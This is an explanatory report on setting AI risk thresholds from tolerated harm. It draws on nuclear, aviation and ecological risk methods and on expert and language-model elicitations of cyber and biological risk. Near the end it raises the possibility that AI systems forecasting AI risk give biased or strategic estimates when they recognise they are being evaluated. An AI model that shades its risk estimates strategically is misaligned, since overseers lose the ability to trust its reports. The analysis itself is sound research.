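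Averaging distributions in this way preserves disagreement, but an expert with an extreme view can dominate the mean. If four experts put the chance of a failure at one in 10,000 and a fifth puts it at one in 100, the mean is about one in 480, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96 per cent of it.

Something similar happened with earthquakes. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied the hazard in the eastern United States for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) studied it for the industry. NUREG-1150 reported results for both studies because its analysts could not say which was right. The mean estimate of how often earthquakes would damage the core at Surry was about once in 8,000 years with Livermore's figures and once in 40,000 years with EPRI's. The first result exceeds the later limit of once in 10,000 years, and the second is well within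 it. The medians differed by a factor of only about 2.5.

The NRC, the industry and the Department of Energy set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find out why. Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis review, chaired it. In 1997 the committee concluded that the main causes were procedural, not technical. Livermore had combined individual experts' answers mechanically, and one expert's predictions of how strongly the ground would shake raised the mean a great deal. EPRI had used teams whose members shared data and argued before answering. When Livermore questioned its experts again in the early 1990s, with more feedback, its estimates moved much closer to EPRI's.

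SSHAC therefore changed what it asked experts to do. An expert may argue for a favourite theory as a "proponent", but must set it aside when acting as an "evaluator", who assesses all the credible theories. The aim is a distribution that represents what the wider technical community would believe if it had studied the same evidence. The study's leader must understand the subject well enough to challenge the experts, and may give an outlying view less weight if the other experts have heard the case for it and find little support for it. Independent reviewers follow the work from the beginning. SSHAC defines four levels of study, from one small team reading the literature to a full panel of evaluators, so that an analyst can match the effort to the importance of the question.

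This gives the leader more power than a fixed rule such as Cooke's performance weights does, and an outlier may be right. Analysts of AI risk could limit the danger by publishing the threshold that each expert's answers imply, much as the NUREG-1150 team published separate results for the two earthquake studies. If one person's estimates move the threshold by a whole level, readers should know that and see the person's reasons.

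### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators also derived their limit for catastrophic failures from a tolerated level of harm. They looked at past records and found about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's own systems, which made one per 10 million hours. For convenience, and without counting, they then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could each be catastrophic, and divided the one-in-10-million rate equally among them. Each failure may therefore happen no more than once in a billion hours.

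No manufacturer can confirm such a figure by testing. To be 95 per cent sure that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years. Refuting the figure is much easier. If the failure happens in the first 10 million hours, the estimate is probably wrong, because the probability of such an early failure would be only 1 per cent if the estimate were right.

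Manufacturers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts, which they can test, and the assumption that duplicate parts fail independently, which is harder to check. The method does not extend to software, which fails because of design errors, not wear. Regulators require stricter development and testing for software whose failure could have worse consequences, but they do not ask for its failure probability.

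The limit also applies only to failures that the manufacturer has classed as catastrophic. On Boeing's 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could make flight-control software push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing put this failure in less serious classes, partly because it assumed pilots would respond correctly within seconds. Two crews were unable to, and 346 people died in crashes in 2018 and 2019.

In 2000 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that nuclear risk studies assumed far fewer mistakes by plant workers than operating experience showed. An advisory committee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defended the method, but conceded that the group's author had to rely on summaries because he had no access to the full assessments. The committee urged the NRC to make the assessments easier to obtain. Outsiders face the same obstacle when AI companies redact the evidence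 behind their risk reports.

### What has to change for AI

A reactor's designers can draw a fault tree because they know its pumps and valves and how they connect. Touzet and colleagues point out that the developers of an AI model have no such blueprint, because training fits billions or trillions of values to data and nobody designs the resulting mechanism. Developers therefore cannot draw a fault tree for the model itself. SaferAI's risk models avoid this problem by breaking down the attack instead, since the steps of a cyberattack are fairly well known. However, an AI system may invent a step that the risk models do not include.

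AI risk analysts also have little failure data. Engineers have seen many pumps fail, but few people have studied attacks by criminals using the latest AI systems, which developers replace within months. By Lewis and colleagues' standard, experts' estimates of how often criminals succeed today deserve more trust than their estimates for a system that nobody has built.

The largest difference is that attackers adapt. Suppose a reactor has two accident sequences, one expected three times in 100,000 years and the other once. Removing the first cuts the risk by three-quarters. If criminals use two methods of attack in the same three-to-one proportion and a developer blocks the more common one, many will switch to the other. They will also search for weaknesses that two safeguards share, so a β estimated from accidental failures would be too low. WASH-1400 left sabotage out of its analysis.

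*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) keeps the logic of the nuclear method but changes its starting point and output. Assessors work through "aspects" of the AI system rather than components. These aspects range from the system's capabilities to the areas of life it could affect. For each one, assessors consider the harm that could come from the system being good or bad at something. A system that is good at chemistry might help a poisoner, for example, while one that is bad at it might give a factory dangerous advice. Assessors also ask how aspects combine and which one is the bottleneck.

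Assessors then trace paths forward from the system's characteristics to the harm, as in an event tree, and backward from the harm to the characteristics that would make it possible, as in a fault tree. As Jackson and colleagues explain, the result is a band for the level of risk rather than a single probability calculated from past failures. Standard scales help different assessors judge severity in the same way, and assessors use a workbook to follow the steps and record their assumptions. That record addresses one of the main complaints in the Lewis review, that hardly anyone could follow a calculation through WASH-1400 from beginning to end.

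Bands reflect how weak the evidence is, but they are too coarse to set a precise threshold. If one band covered annual risks from 0.1 to 1 per cent, levels 0 and 1 of the blackout example would both fall in it, and a developer with a limit of 0.5 per cent could not tell that level 0 meets the limit but level 1 does not. The method is better suited to finding scenarios that a list of known attacks would miss. Modellers can then ask experts for numerical estimates for the few scenarios that could bring the risk close to the limit.

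## What ecological risk models learned

Like AI developers, ecologists have no blueprint of the systems they try to predict and little data on the worst outcomes, such as extinction, so they rely heavily on expert judgment. Many use Bayesian networks, and ecologists helped develop the IDEA protocol for questioning experts. They also have decades of experience using simple triggers, such as a fall in population, as proxies for a probability of harm.

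### A network for river fish

Native fish in the Goulburn River catchment in Victoria, Australia, have declined over the past century. In *Parameterisation and evaluation of a Bayesian network*, Pollino and colleagues (2007) used this catchment to develop a method for combining expert opinion with field data. They had a working prototype by 2005.

The prototype has five linked parts: water quality, water flow, physical habitat, the fish population's biological potential, and the diversity of species. It predicts the abundance and diversity of native fish at 23 sites, one and five years ahead. The team had no data on how many young fish survived, so it chose outcomes that existing surveys could measure. Where possible, it took the boundaries between a variable's states from management guidelines, such as water-quality targets.

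Ecologists and resource managers filled in the probability tables for variables with little or no data and rated their confidence in each table. They were more confident in the physical and chemical links than in the biological ones. The field data consisted of 949 cases, with only three from some sites and 272 from one.

The team combined the two sources by treating each expert table as if it came from an imaginary sample. Suppose experts expect fish to be scarce in 70 per cent of cases where the water is poor, and fish were scarce in 8 of the 20 such cases in the data. If the experts' opinion counts as 10 cases, the combined estimate is (7 + 8) / (10 + 20) = 50 per cent. If it counts as one case, the estimate is 41 per cent.

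The team started with larger imaginary samples for the tables that experts were more confident about, then adjusted the sample sizes by trial and error. They gave the experts more weight when the data changed a table in a way that seemed unrealistic, and less when the table barely changed. In the last trial, the experts' table for water quality counted as 24 cases and their table for physical habitat counted as one. The data can correct the experts' tables, but how much depends partly on what the modellers consider realistic.

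The team set aside a fifth of the cases for testing. The network's most likely state was wrong in 5.8 per cent of them for abundance and in none for diversity. The team attributed these low error rates to a lack of variety in the data. If 94 per cent of surveys find scarce fish, a network that always predicts scarcity will be wrong only 6 per cent of the time. A model of AI risk that predicts no catastrophe next year could score similarly well without containing any useful information.

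Other checks were less formal. Ecologists and managers went through the model and approved of it, and its predictions followed roughly the same pattern along the river as the fish counts. The team also varied the probabilities one at a time and found most had little effect on the results. A more demanding test would be to predict how fish will respond when managers change something, such as the release of water from a dam, and then compare the prediction with what happens. The team recommended field tests of this kind.

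### How often ecologists validate their networks

*Guidelines for developing and updating Bayesian belief networks* (Marcot, Steventon and colleagues, 2006) recommends building a network in stages. Modellers first diagram the suspected causes of an outcome, then turn the diagram into a working "alpha" model that only they and their reviewers should use. They revise it into a "beta" model after expert review and testing against real cases, and use further data to produce the version for managers. The paper also recommends giving each variable no more than three parents and five states where possible, to keep the probability tables manageable. Three parents with five states each still require a table with 5³ = 125 rows, so modellers who have to rely on experts should usually stay well below these limits.

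*Bayesian Networks in Environmental Risk Assessment* (Kaikkonen, Parviainen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 72 studies and found that a high proportion did not validate their models. The most common method of validation was comparison with other models, which can show agreement but not accuracy. Many studies used sensitivity analysis, but mainly to find the most influential variables rather than to look for mistakes. More than half got probabilities from outside experts, but a surprisingly large number did not explain how they had obtained probabilities from experts or other sources.

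Few of the networks were also visibly connected to decisions. Only 18 of the 72 included possible management actions or the value of different outcomes, and only two were in use when the papers appeared. The review covered only peer-reviewed articles, so it may have missed networks that government agencies use without publishing them. Jackson and colleagues support their proposal for AI partly by pointing to the success of Bayesian networks in other fields of risk management. In ecology, however, there is much more evidence that researchers can build these networks than that the networks predict well or improve decisions.

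### The Red List: decline in place of extinction risk

The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) sorts threatened species into three categories: vulnerable, endangered and critically endangered. According to a document from CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, a 1991 proposal by Georgina Mace and Russell Lande defined the categories by probability of extinction. It then added criteria based on population size and decline that roughly matched those probabilities.

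The modern list has five criteria, and the table shows their main cut-offs. IUCN's *Summary of the Five Criteria (A-E)* lists further conditions for some of them. For example, a species must also be declining to qualify under C.

| Criterion | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically endangered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: decline over 10 years or three generations | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| B: range smaller than | 20,000 km² | 5,000 km² | 100 km² |
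| C: adults fewer than, with decline | 10,000 | 2,500 | 250 |
| D: adults fewer than | 1,000 | 250 | 50 |
| E: probability of extinction | 10% in 100 years | 20% in 20 years or five generations | 50% in 10 years or three generations |

A species needs to meet only one criterion, and it is assigned the most severe category it reaches under any of them. Assessors rarely use criterion E because they seldom have enough data. *Population Viability Analysis in the Classification of Threatened Species* (Gärdenfors, 2000) compared the criteria for Swedish animals and plants whose extinction risk researchers had estimated. Criterion E almost always gave a less severe category than criteria A to D did.

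A simple model explains much of the disagreement. Suppose the logarithm of a population's size changes by an average of μ a year, with random variation of standard deviation σ. If x is the logarithm of the current population, the probability that it falls to a single animal within t years is:

P = Φ((−μt − x) / (σ√t)) + exp(−2μx/σ²) × Φ((μt − x) / (σ√t))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take two populations that both shrink by about 5 per cent a year (μ = −0.05, σ = 0.2), one with a million animals and the other with 100. Each loses about 78 per cent of its animals in 30 years. If a generation lasts ten years, criterion A classes both as endangered. But the smaller population has a 66 per cent chance of extinction within a century, and the larger has a chance below one in 100,000.

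The Japanese eel is a real case of this kind. *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk* (Hakoyama, 2025) applied the model to 64 years of harvest records. The Red List classifies the eel as endangered because of its decline, but its estimated extinction probability is far below every cut-off in criterion E.

Ecologists have long disputed whether estimated extinction probabilities mean anything. In 2000 John Fieberg and Stephen Ellner concluded that forecasts are reliable only for about 10 to 20 per cent of the period for which records exist, so a 100-year forecast would need at least 500 years of records. The same year, Barry Brook and colleagues tested forecasts on 21 well-studied populations and found that they closely matched what happened. Ellner and others replied that the forecasts were right on average but very uncertain for any one species. Hakoyama's calculations show that even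 limited data can give a narrow interval if the true probability is close to 0 or 1.

This is less reassuring for AI, where the limit itself may be close to 0. An interval from 0.1 to 3 per cent is narrow enough to show that a species' extinction risk is below criterion E's cut-off of 10 per cent, but too wide to show whether an AI system meets a limit of 1 per cent.

The criteria can also be tested against what happened to the species. *Analysing biodiversity and conservation knowledge products to support regional environmental assessments* (Brooks et al., 2016) describes a comparison covering the world's birds from 1988 to 2004 and Australia's from 1750 to 2000. Species moved between categories at broadly the rates that criterion E implies, except that far fewer critically endangered species died out than it implies. The researchers suspected that conservationists had saved some of these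 species by concentrating on the most threatened. If a trigger leads to effective action, the harm that justified it becomes rarer, and the original estimate may look too high.

Criterion A's apparent false alarms may also be early warnings. Keuth, Fritz and Zurell (2026), in *Models used for Red List assessments underestimate climate-related extinction risk*, simulated 16 invented species in a warming climate. Species qualified for the two more severe categories considerably later under criterion E than under criterion A, in some cases by as much as 20 generations. But the researchers designed the simulation so that every species died out, so it could measure how late a warning came but not how often a criterion would flag a species that was going to survive.

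The simulation also tested habitat forecasts, which assessors often use when they cannot forecast a population. They assume that a species loses animals in proportion to its habitat. This worked for species whose range only shrank. Species that had to move to new areas often lost animals much faster than habitat, because they could not reach the new areas in time. Judged by their true numbers, these species became critically endangered after an average of 14 years, but the habitat forecasts did not show it until year 25. Benchmark scores could mislead modellers in the same way if they assume a linear relationship between score and harm.

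### A limit on deaths, tuned by simulation

Fishing nets kill whales, dolphins and seals by accident. In 1994 Congress amended the Marine Mammal Protection Act to limit the number of deaths that people may cause in each population. The limit, called potential biological removal or PBR, comes from a formula that Taylor, Scott and colleagues (2003), in *Suggested Guidelines for Recovery Factors for Endangered Marine Mammals*, set out:

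PBR = N_min × ½R_max × F_r

N_min is a deliberately low estimate of the population. R_max is the fastest rate at which the population can grow, usually taken as 4 per cent a year for whales and dolphins and 12 per cent for seals. F_r is a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1, with a default of 0.1 for endangered species.

The law did not specify how low the population estimate should be. In work published in 1998, Paul Wade, a biologist working with the US fisheries service, answered this question by simulating the whole procedure. In each simulation a population grew, an imprecise survey estimated its size, the formula turned the estimate into a limit, and people killed about that many animals. Wade then checked whether at least 95 per cent of the simulated populations met each of two goals. A population that started at its most productive size had to be at least that large 20 years later.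 One that started at 30 per cent of the number its environment could support had to recover to its most productive size within 100 years.

If surveys and death counts had no systematic errors, the formula met both goals when N_min was about the 20th percentile of the survey estimate, a figure that the true population has roughly an 80 per cent chance of exceeding. For a lognormal distribution it is:

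N_min = N / exp(0.842 × √ln(1 + CV²))

N is the survey's best estimate, and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the typical error as a share of that estimate. The table gives the limit for two surveys that each estimate a population of 10,000 dolphins.

| Survey error (CV) | N_min | Yearly limit, F_r = 0.5 | Yearly limit, F_r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8,464 | 85 | 17 |
| 0.8 | 5,531 | 55 | 11 |

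Using the best estimate with no recovery factor would give a limit of 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 deaths. The best estimate is too high about half the time, and the error is larger when the survey is poor. Using the low estimate protects the animals from this error and gives the fishing industry a reason to support better surveys, because a more precise survey raises the limit.

The recovery factor guards against errors that the survey's stated precision does not cover. In further simulations with biased information, Wade found that a factor of 0.5 met both goals. The simplest model of population growth, the logistic, shows why the factor matters. In that model, a population is most productive at half the number its environment can support. With the more precise survey and no recovery factor, the population settles at about 58 per cent of what the environment can support, but at only 15 per cent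 if people kill twice as many animals as they report. With a factor of 0.5, it settles at 79 per cent if the reports are right and 58 per cent if the true number killed is double.

Caution in separate inputs can compound without anyone noticing, but Wade chose PBR's two cautious inputs by testing their combined effect against a stated probability of success. The formula's constants already incorporate this difficult probability calculation, so users need only a survey and a death count.

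### Triggers that nobody acted on

When deaths in a population affected by fisheries exceed the PBR limit, the law calls for a plan to bring them back below it. The North Atlantic right whale shows that even this may not be enough. With a minimum population of about 330 and a recovery factor of 0.1, its limit is roughly 0.7 deaths a year. In the late 2010s, fishing gear and ships were killing or seriously injuring about eight a year, counting only the known cases. In July 2022 a federal court ruled that the government's measures for the lobster fishery did not comply with the law. That December, Congress declared those measures sufficient until the end of 2028.

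A Red List category, by contrast, does not require anyone to act. Biologists had recorded the decline of the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small Australian bat, since the 1990s, and Australia listed it as critically endangered in 2006. The listing did not commit the government to capturing bats for breeding once their numbers fell to a set level. The government did not approve a capture attempt until mid-2009. The capture team found only one bat, failed to catch it, and last detected it that August.

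Protecting the bat required an action agreed in advance and the people and money to carry it out. There was an agreed response for the whale, but the legislature could suspend it when the cost to an industry became clear. An AI developer can suspend its own commitment even more easily, unless the commitment is legally binding.

### Simulating the rule for an AI threshold

Wade's approach would change how a developer checks a capability threshold. In the blackout example, the threshold was level 2, and safeguards that stopped 72 per cent of otherwise successful attacks kept the annual risk to the limit of 1 per cent. Suppose that tests misclassify a level 2 system as level 1 a fifth of the time, and that when they classify it correctly, the safeguards take three months to install after release. The risk in the first year is then 3.5 per cent if the system is misclassified and 1.6 per cent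 if it is not. The average is 2 per cent, twice the limit, even though the threshold and the required safeguards are correct.

A developer could meet the limit by installing the safeguards before release and acting on any result at or above level 1. This low trigger is equivalent to a low population estimate, because the cautious error for capability is to guess too high. The developer would also end up putting safeguards on systems that are really at level 1 and do not need them. More accurate tests would let the developer raise the trigger again, just as better surveys raise the limit on dolphin deaths.

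However, the simulation would rest on weaker evidence than Wade's. Biologists have watched many populations grow and know roughly how fast whales can breed, whereas estimates of how benchmark scores relate to successful attacks come mostly from expert judgement. A whale population also changes by only a few per cent a year, so a limit set slightly too high does little damage before the next survey. An AI system can be a whole level more capable than the last one its developer tested, and if the developer has published the weights, it cannot correct the mistake by lowering the threshold the next year.

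## What elicited risk models of AI have found

Since 2025, several groups have asked experts, and more recently language models, how likely various harms would be at specified levels of AI capability. The questions cover cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics, and global catastrophe.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* presents nine models. The attackers range from an amateur who alters a small firm's invoices to state hackers who steal secrets. The other models cover data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, a gang that floods websites with traffic, ransomware attacks on small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure. Each model estimates the expected annual loss in dollars at three levels of AI capability: a baseline without useful AI, the best benchmark scores of October 2025, and "saturation",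 where a system solves every task in Cybench and BountyBench.

Human experts estimated the effects of AI in only one of the nine risk models, the one covering ransomware attacks on small companies. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Their estimates cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks to collect. For the other eight models, SaferAI used LLM-simulated experts, prompting Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer elicitation questions in the role of a specialist.

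In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the AI of October 2025 than at baseline, and much higher still at saturation. Amateur phishing had the largest initial increase. The simulated experts reasoned that AI could already write personalised emails and research victims. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI in these models.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected losses fell below baseline with the AI of October 2025. The simulated experts argued that the tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. They lowered several factors a little, and these small reductions multiplied into a large one. But part of the fall comes from how the simulation handles ranges. For quantities such as damage, it fits a distribution with this mean:

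mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

SaferAI found that its simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, even though the prompt included the baseline ranges. This can lower the calculated loss even when the best guess rises. Suppose the best guess for baseline damage is $100,000, with a range from $10,000 to $1 million and a mean of $235,000. A simulated expert then raises the best guess to $110,000, which implies that AI makes attacks slightly worse, but narrows the range to between $80,000 and $140,000. The mean falls to $110,000, less than half the baseline.

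SaferAI also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change in risk. Because the factors multiply, it compared the logarithms of their increases. In the blackout example, attempts triple between level 0 and level 4, success at the first step rises fivefold and success at the second rises tenfold, so the rate of blackouts rises 150-fold. These factors account for 22, 32 and 46 per cent of the logarithmic increase, respectively. No factor was consistently the largest contributor across SaferAI's models, and the number of attempts per attacker never was in any of them.

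For ransomware attacks on small companies, the AI of late 2025 mainly helped attackers gain administrator rights and helped little with moving from one machine to another. AI at saturation helped with both. A developer could therefore treat rapid progress in AI's ability to move between machines as a warning that the risk was about to rise.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert estimated only a third of the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks. The mean of the combined risk distribution was above its 75th percentile, which happens when a few very high values dominate. A regulator who set a limit on the mean could therefore be relying mostly on one expert, as with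 Livermore's earthquake estimates.

Each of these models gives an expected loss for every combination of Cybench and BountyBench levels, so a regulator with a limit on annual losses could use them to set a threshold. However, SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

Murray and colleagues had earlier tried the approach on a smaller scale, asking experts to relate Cybench results to a single factor in a risk model. A regulator could not derive a threshold from one factor alone. In the blackout example, a regulator who knew only that the chance of a break-in rises from 12 to 20 per cent could not tell whether the annual risk exceeds 1 per cent.

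### Epidemic risk if AI passes a test

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked for the overall risk directly instead of dividing it into steps. Respondents estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again assuming that AI had achieved particular results by early 2026, covering 13 capabilities.

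The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. Fifty-nine per cent of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The table gives the experts' median answers.

| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
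| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row include measures against jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's restrictions) and keeping the most capable models' weights private. The screening is a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. Together, the safeguards and screening remove (1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3), or 89 per cent, of the added risk. An AI developer could not count on the full reduction, because part of it depends on governments passing the screening law.

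The median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 model already matched them when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested it in April 2025, only months after the survey. A developer that had used these forecasts to plan its safeguards would have expected at least five more years.

If the limit were 1 per cent a year, an AI that matched the virologists would be over the threshold. The study doesn't show at what lower score the risk first exceeds 1 per cent, because its questions covered separate achievements instead of successive levels on one scale. The 1.5 per cent estimate may also reflect more than skill in virology. Respondents who expected AI to reach this level only after 2030 would probably take reaching it by early 2026 as a sign that AI in general was advancing faster than they had thought.

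Luca Righetti and John Halstead have made risk estimates that depend on the results of uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people with a task. Murray and colleagues give the example of AI causing a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. Righetti and Halstead estimate how much this would raise the probability of, say, an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. Such estimates suit a limit on added risk. If a 10-point increase in the share added 0.4 points to the annual risk (an invented figure) and the limit were 0.2 points, the threshold would be a 5-point increase, assuming that risk rises in proportion.

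### Forecasts compared with a laboratory trial

In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran an uplift study of this type. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use several language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three tasks (6.6 per cent), compared with four of the 77 who also had language models (5.2 per cent).

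Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict these results. The median forecasts were 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the group with language models. Four of the 77 participants in the language model group succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 13 per cent, so the forecast for that group was clearly too high. The 30 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, did best, with medians of 8 and 16 per cent, while the 17 virologists did worst, with 30 and 40 per cent. These differences are uncertain because there were few forecasters of each type.

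After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who took a second survey lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, nine raised them, and 30 left them unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Parry and colleagues defined a large outbreak as one that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage.

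The two biology surveys suggest that forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a test of expertise and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. Results from computer-based tasks fit this pattern. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models can enable people with little biology training to perform at or above expert level on such tasks.

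### Reading a threshold from the trial forecasts

Parry and colleagues also asked how high the risk would be if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, for each of several possible results. In every case, respondents were to assume that about 5 per cent of the internet group succeeded. Unlike the virology survey, this question gives risk estimates for several points on one scale.

| Novices with language models who succeed | Median annual risk of a large outbreak |
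|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

Suppose society tolerates a 1 per cent annual risk. Between the second and third rows, the risk rises by 0.6 points as the success rate rises by 25. On a straight line, it reaches 1 per cent when the success rate is:

25 + 25 × (1 − 0.7) / (1.3 − 0.7) = 37.5 per cent

The if-then commitment could then require extra safeguards once more than 37.5 per cent of novices using AI complete the three tasks. If the risk grows exponentially rather than linearly between the two rows, the threshold is 39 per cent, so the choice of curve makes little difference. With a limit of 0.5 per cent and linear growth, the threshold would be 15 per cent.

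The trial's size matters more. With 77 people using AI, a developer who wants to be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below 37.5 per cent must see no more than about 28 per cent succeed. A larger trial would let the developer set this cutoff closer to 37.5 per cent.

Disagreement among the forecasters makes the most difference. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the outbreak risk at 1 per cent or more without any assumption about a future trial, which means that by their estimates it has already reached the limit. Another quarter put it at 0.005 per cent or less, so their estimates would have to rise at least 200-fold to reach the limit. Parry and colleagues report that views were much closer in the second survey, after participants had seen the trial results and one another's forecasts. The evidence may have persuaded them, or they may have moved towards the group.

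The forecasters expected only 7 per cent of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. If they are right, this threshold is many years away. But the virology forecasts were wrong by at least five years, so a developer should repeat the trial regularly instead of relying on their forecast.

The virology test and the laboratory trial also imply different levels of risk from the AI of mid-2025. Because o3 had matched the virologists, the first survey implies an annual risk of 1.5 per cent, which is above a 1 per cent limit. The laboratory trial implies about 0.3 per cent, well below it. Parry and colleagues' respondents also gave an initial median of 0.3 per cent when asked without conditions, although AI had passed the virology test months earlier. These were different respondents, and some may not have known about the test result, but the conflict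 suggests that experts may overestimate how much they would change their minds if AI passed a test. When the two indicators conflict, the laboratory trial is the better basis for a threshold because its tasks are closer to what an attacker would have to do.

### Language models as simulated experts

To simulate experts, SaferAI wrote descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists with different skills. It prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 with one of these roles and the baseline figures, and asked it to break the benchmark task into steps, judge their difficulty, make a first estimate, consider the range, and give a final answer. A second round did not noticeably improve the estimates, so SaferAI used only one round. A human specialist checked all the results for implausible values.

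In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the nine human experts' on average, and never more than 15 per cent away. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps compound across factors, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts'.

An error of this size could move a threshold. If simulated experts estimated every rate in the blackout example at a tenth of its true value, a developer with a limit of 1 per cent would set the threshold at level 3 instead of level 2. Systems at level 2 would then need no extra safeguards, although their true risk is 3.5 per cent a year.

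The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. SaferAI acknowledges that this may be because the five roles were too similar. The same language model played all five, so any mistake in what it had learned about cybercrime could affect every answer. Using several language models would help, though models trained on much of the same text may still share mistakes.

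Some of the simulated experts' estimates fell when the benchmark task became harder, even though the prompt specified that the system could also solve all the easier tasks. SaferAI suggests that the estimates may depend on how relevant the task seems to the attack step, or that the language model may estimate difficulty more accurately than SaferAI ranked it. The human experts' risk curve was smoother but not necessarily more accurate, because they saw all five tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising estimates.

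In earlier tests at SaferAI, Quarks and colleagues (2025) found that simulated experts' estimates were consistent with those of the more conservative human experts. Jackson and colleagues consider these estimates coherent and plausible in direction, but note that nobody has shown them to be accurate in absolute terms. Because groups of human experts also disagree, matching one group is weak evidence of accuracy. Jackson and colleagues also cite Selby and colleagues, who found that language models' estimates vary by model and are biased towards situations well represented in their training data. Attacks that AI makes possible for the first time are not well represented in that data.

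### Forecasts of catastrophe by AI systems

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of risk forecasts made entirely by language models. At launch it reported the median forecast of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The table compares AIRO's forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population with those of a human expert panel, which answered a similar question in May and June. The figures come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

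| By the end of | AIRO | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

Here the language models gave higher estimates than the human experts, whereas SaferAI's simulated experts gave lower ones. The two projects used different models and asked about very different harms. Even so, an analyst cannot correct language models' estimates by assuming that they always err in the same direction.

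The institute argues that these forecasts are trustworthy because an AI model equalled superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. But researchers can score forecasts only for events whose outcomes they know, and no AI catastrophe of this size has happened. A model could therefore forecast elections well and still be wrong by a factor of ten about catastrophes.

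AIRO also links risk to capability. Each language model predicts the highest score that any AI system will have reached in six months' time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The median prediction for March 2027 was 176. Each model then forecasts the risk if the score turns out to be higher or lower than it predicted. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, the forecast risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47 to about 0.67 per cent. This result is not enough to set a threshold, because the 75th percentile is a different score for each model and a single increase does not show how risk changes across a range of scores. But language models can answer many more questions than people can, so the institute could easily ask them about 20 fixed scores.

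Jackson and colleagues object that AI systems would be judging the risks of AI. As systems become more capable and better at recognising when they are being evaluated, their estimates may become biased or even strategic. In SaferAI's study, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's own Cybench score helped to define the October 2025 capability level, so in eight scenarios the model was estimating how much a system like itself would help criminals. In two of them, the estimated risk fell. The narrowed ranges could explain at least part of this without any bias, but an outsider could not rule out bias from the estimates alone.

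Human experts can be biased too, especially if an AI company pays them, but a developer can train a language model and can easily try several until one gives a convenient answer. AIRO's forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 per cent for Opus 5 to 7.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, so the choice of model can change the result fivefold. A developer who uses simulated experts should therefore name the models and publish the prompts before seeing any estimates, and include models from other companies.

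Jackson and colleagues add that policymakers may distrust automated estimates even if they are accurate, and suggest combining them with human oversight. One way to do this would be to use language models to fill in the whole risk model, then calculate which answers affect the threshold most and ask human experts about those.

### When AI systems reach the top of the scale

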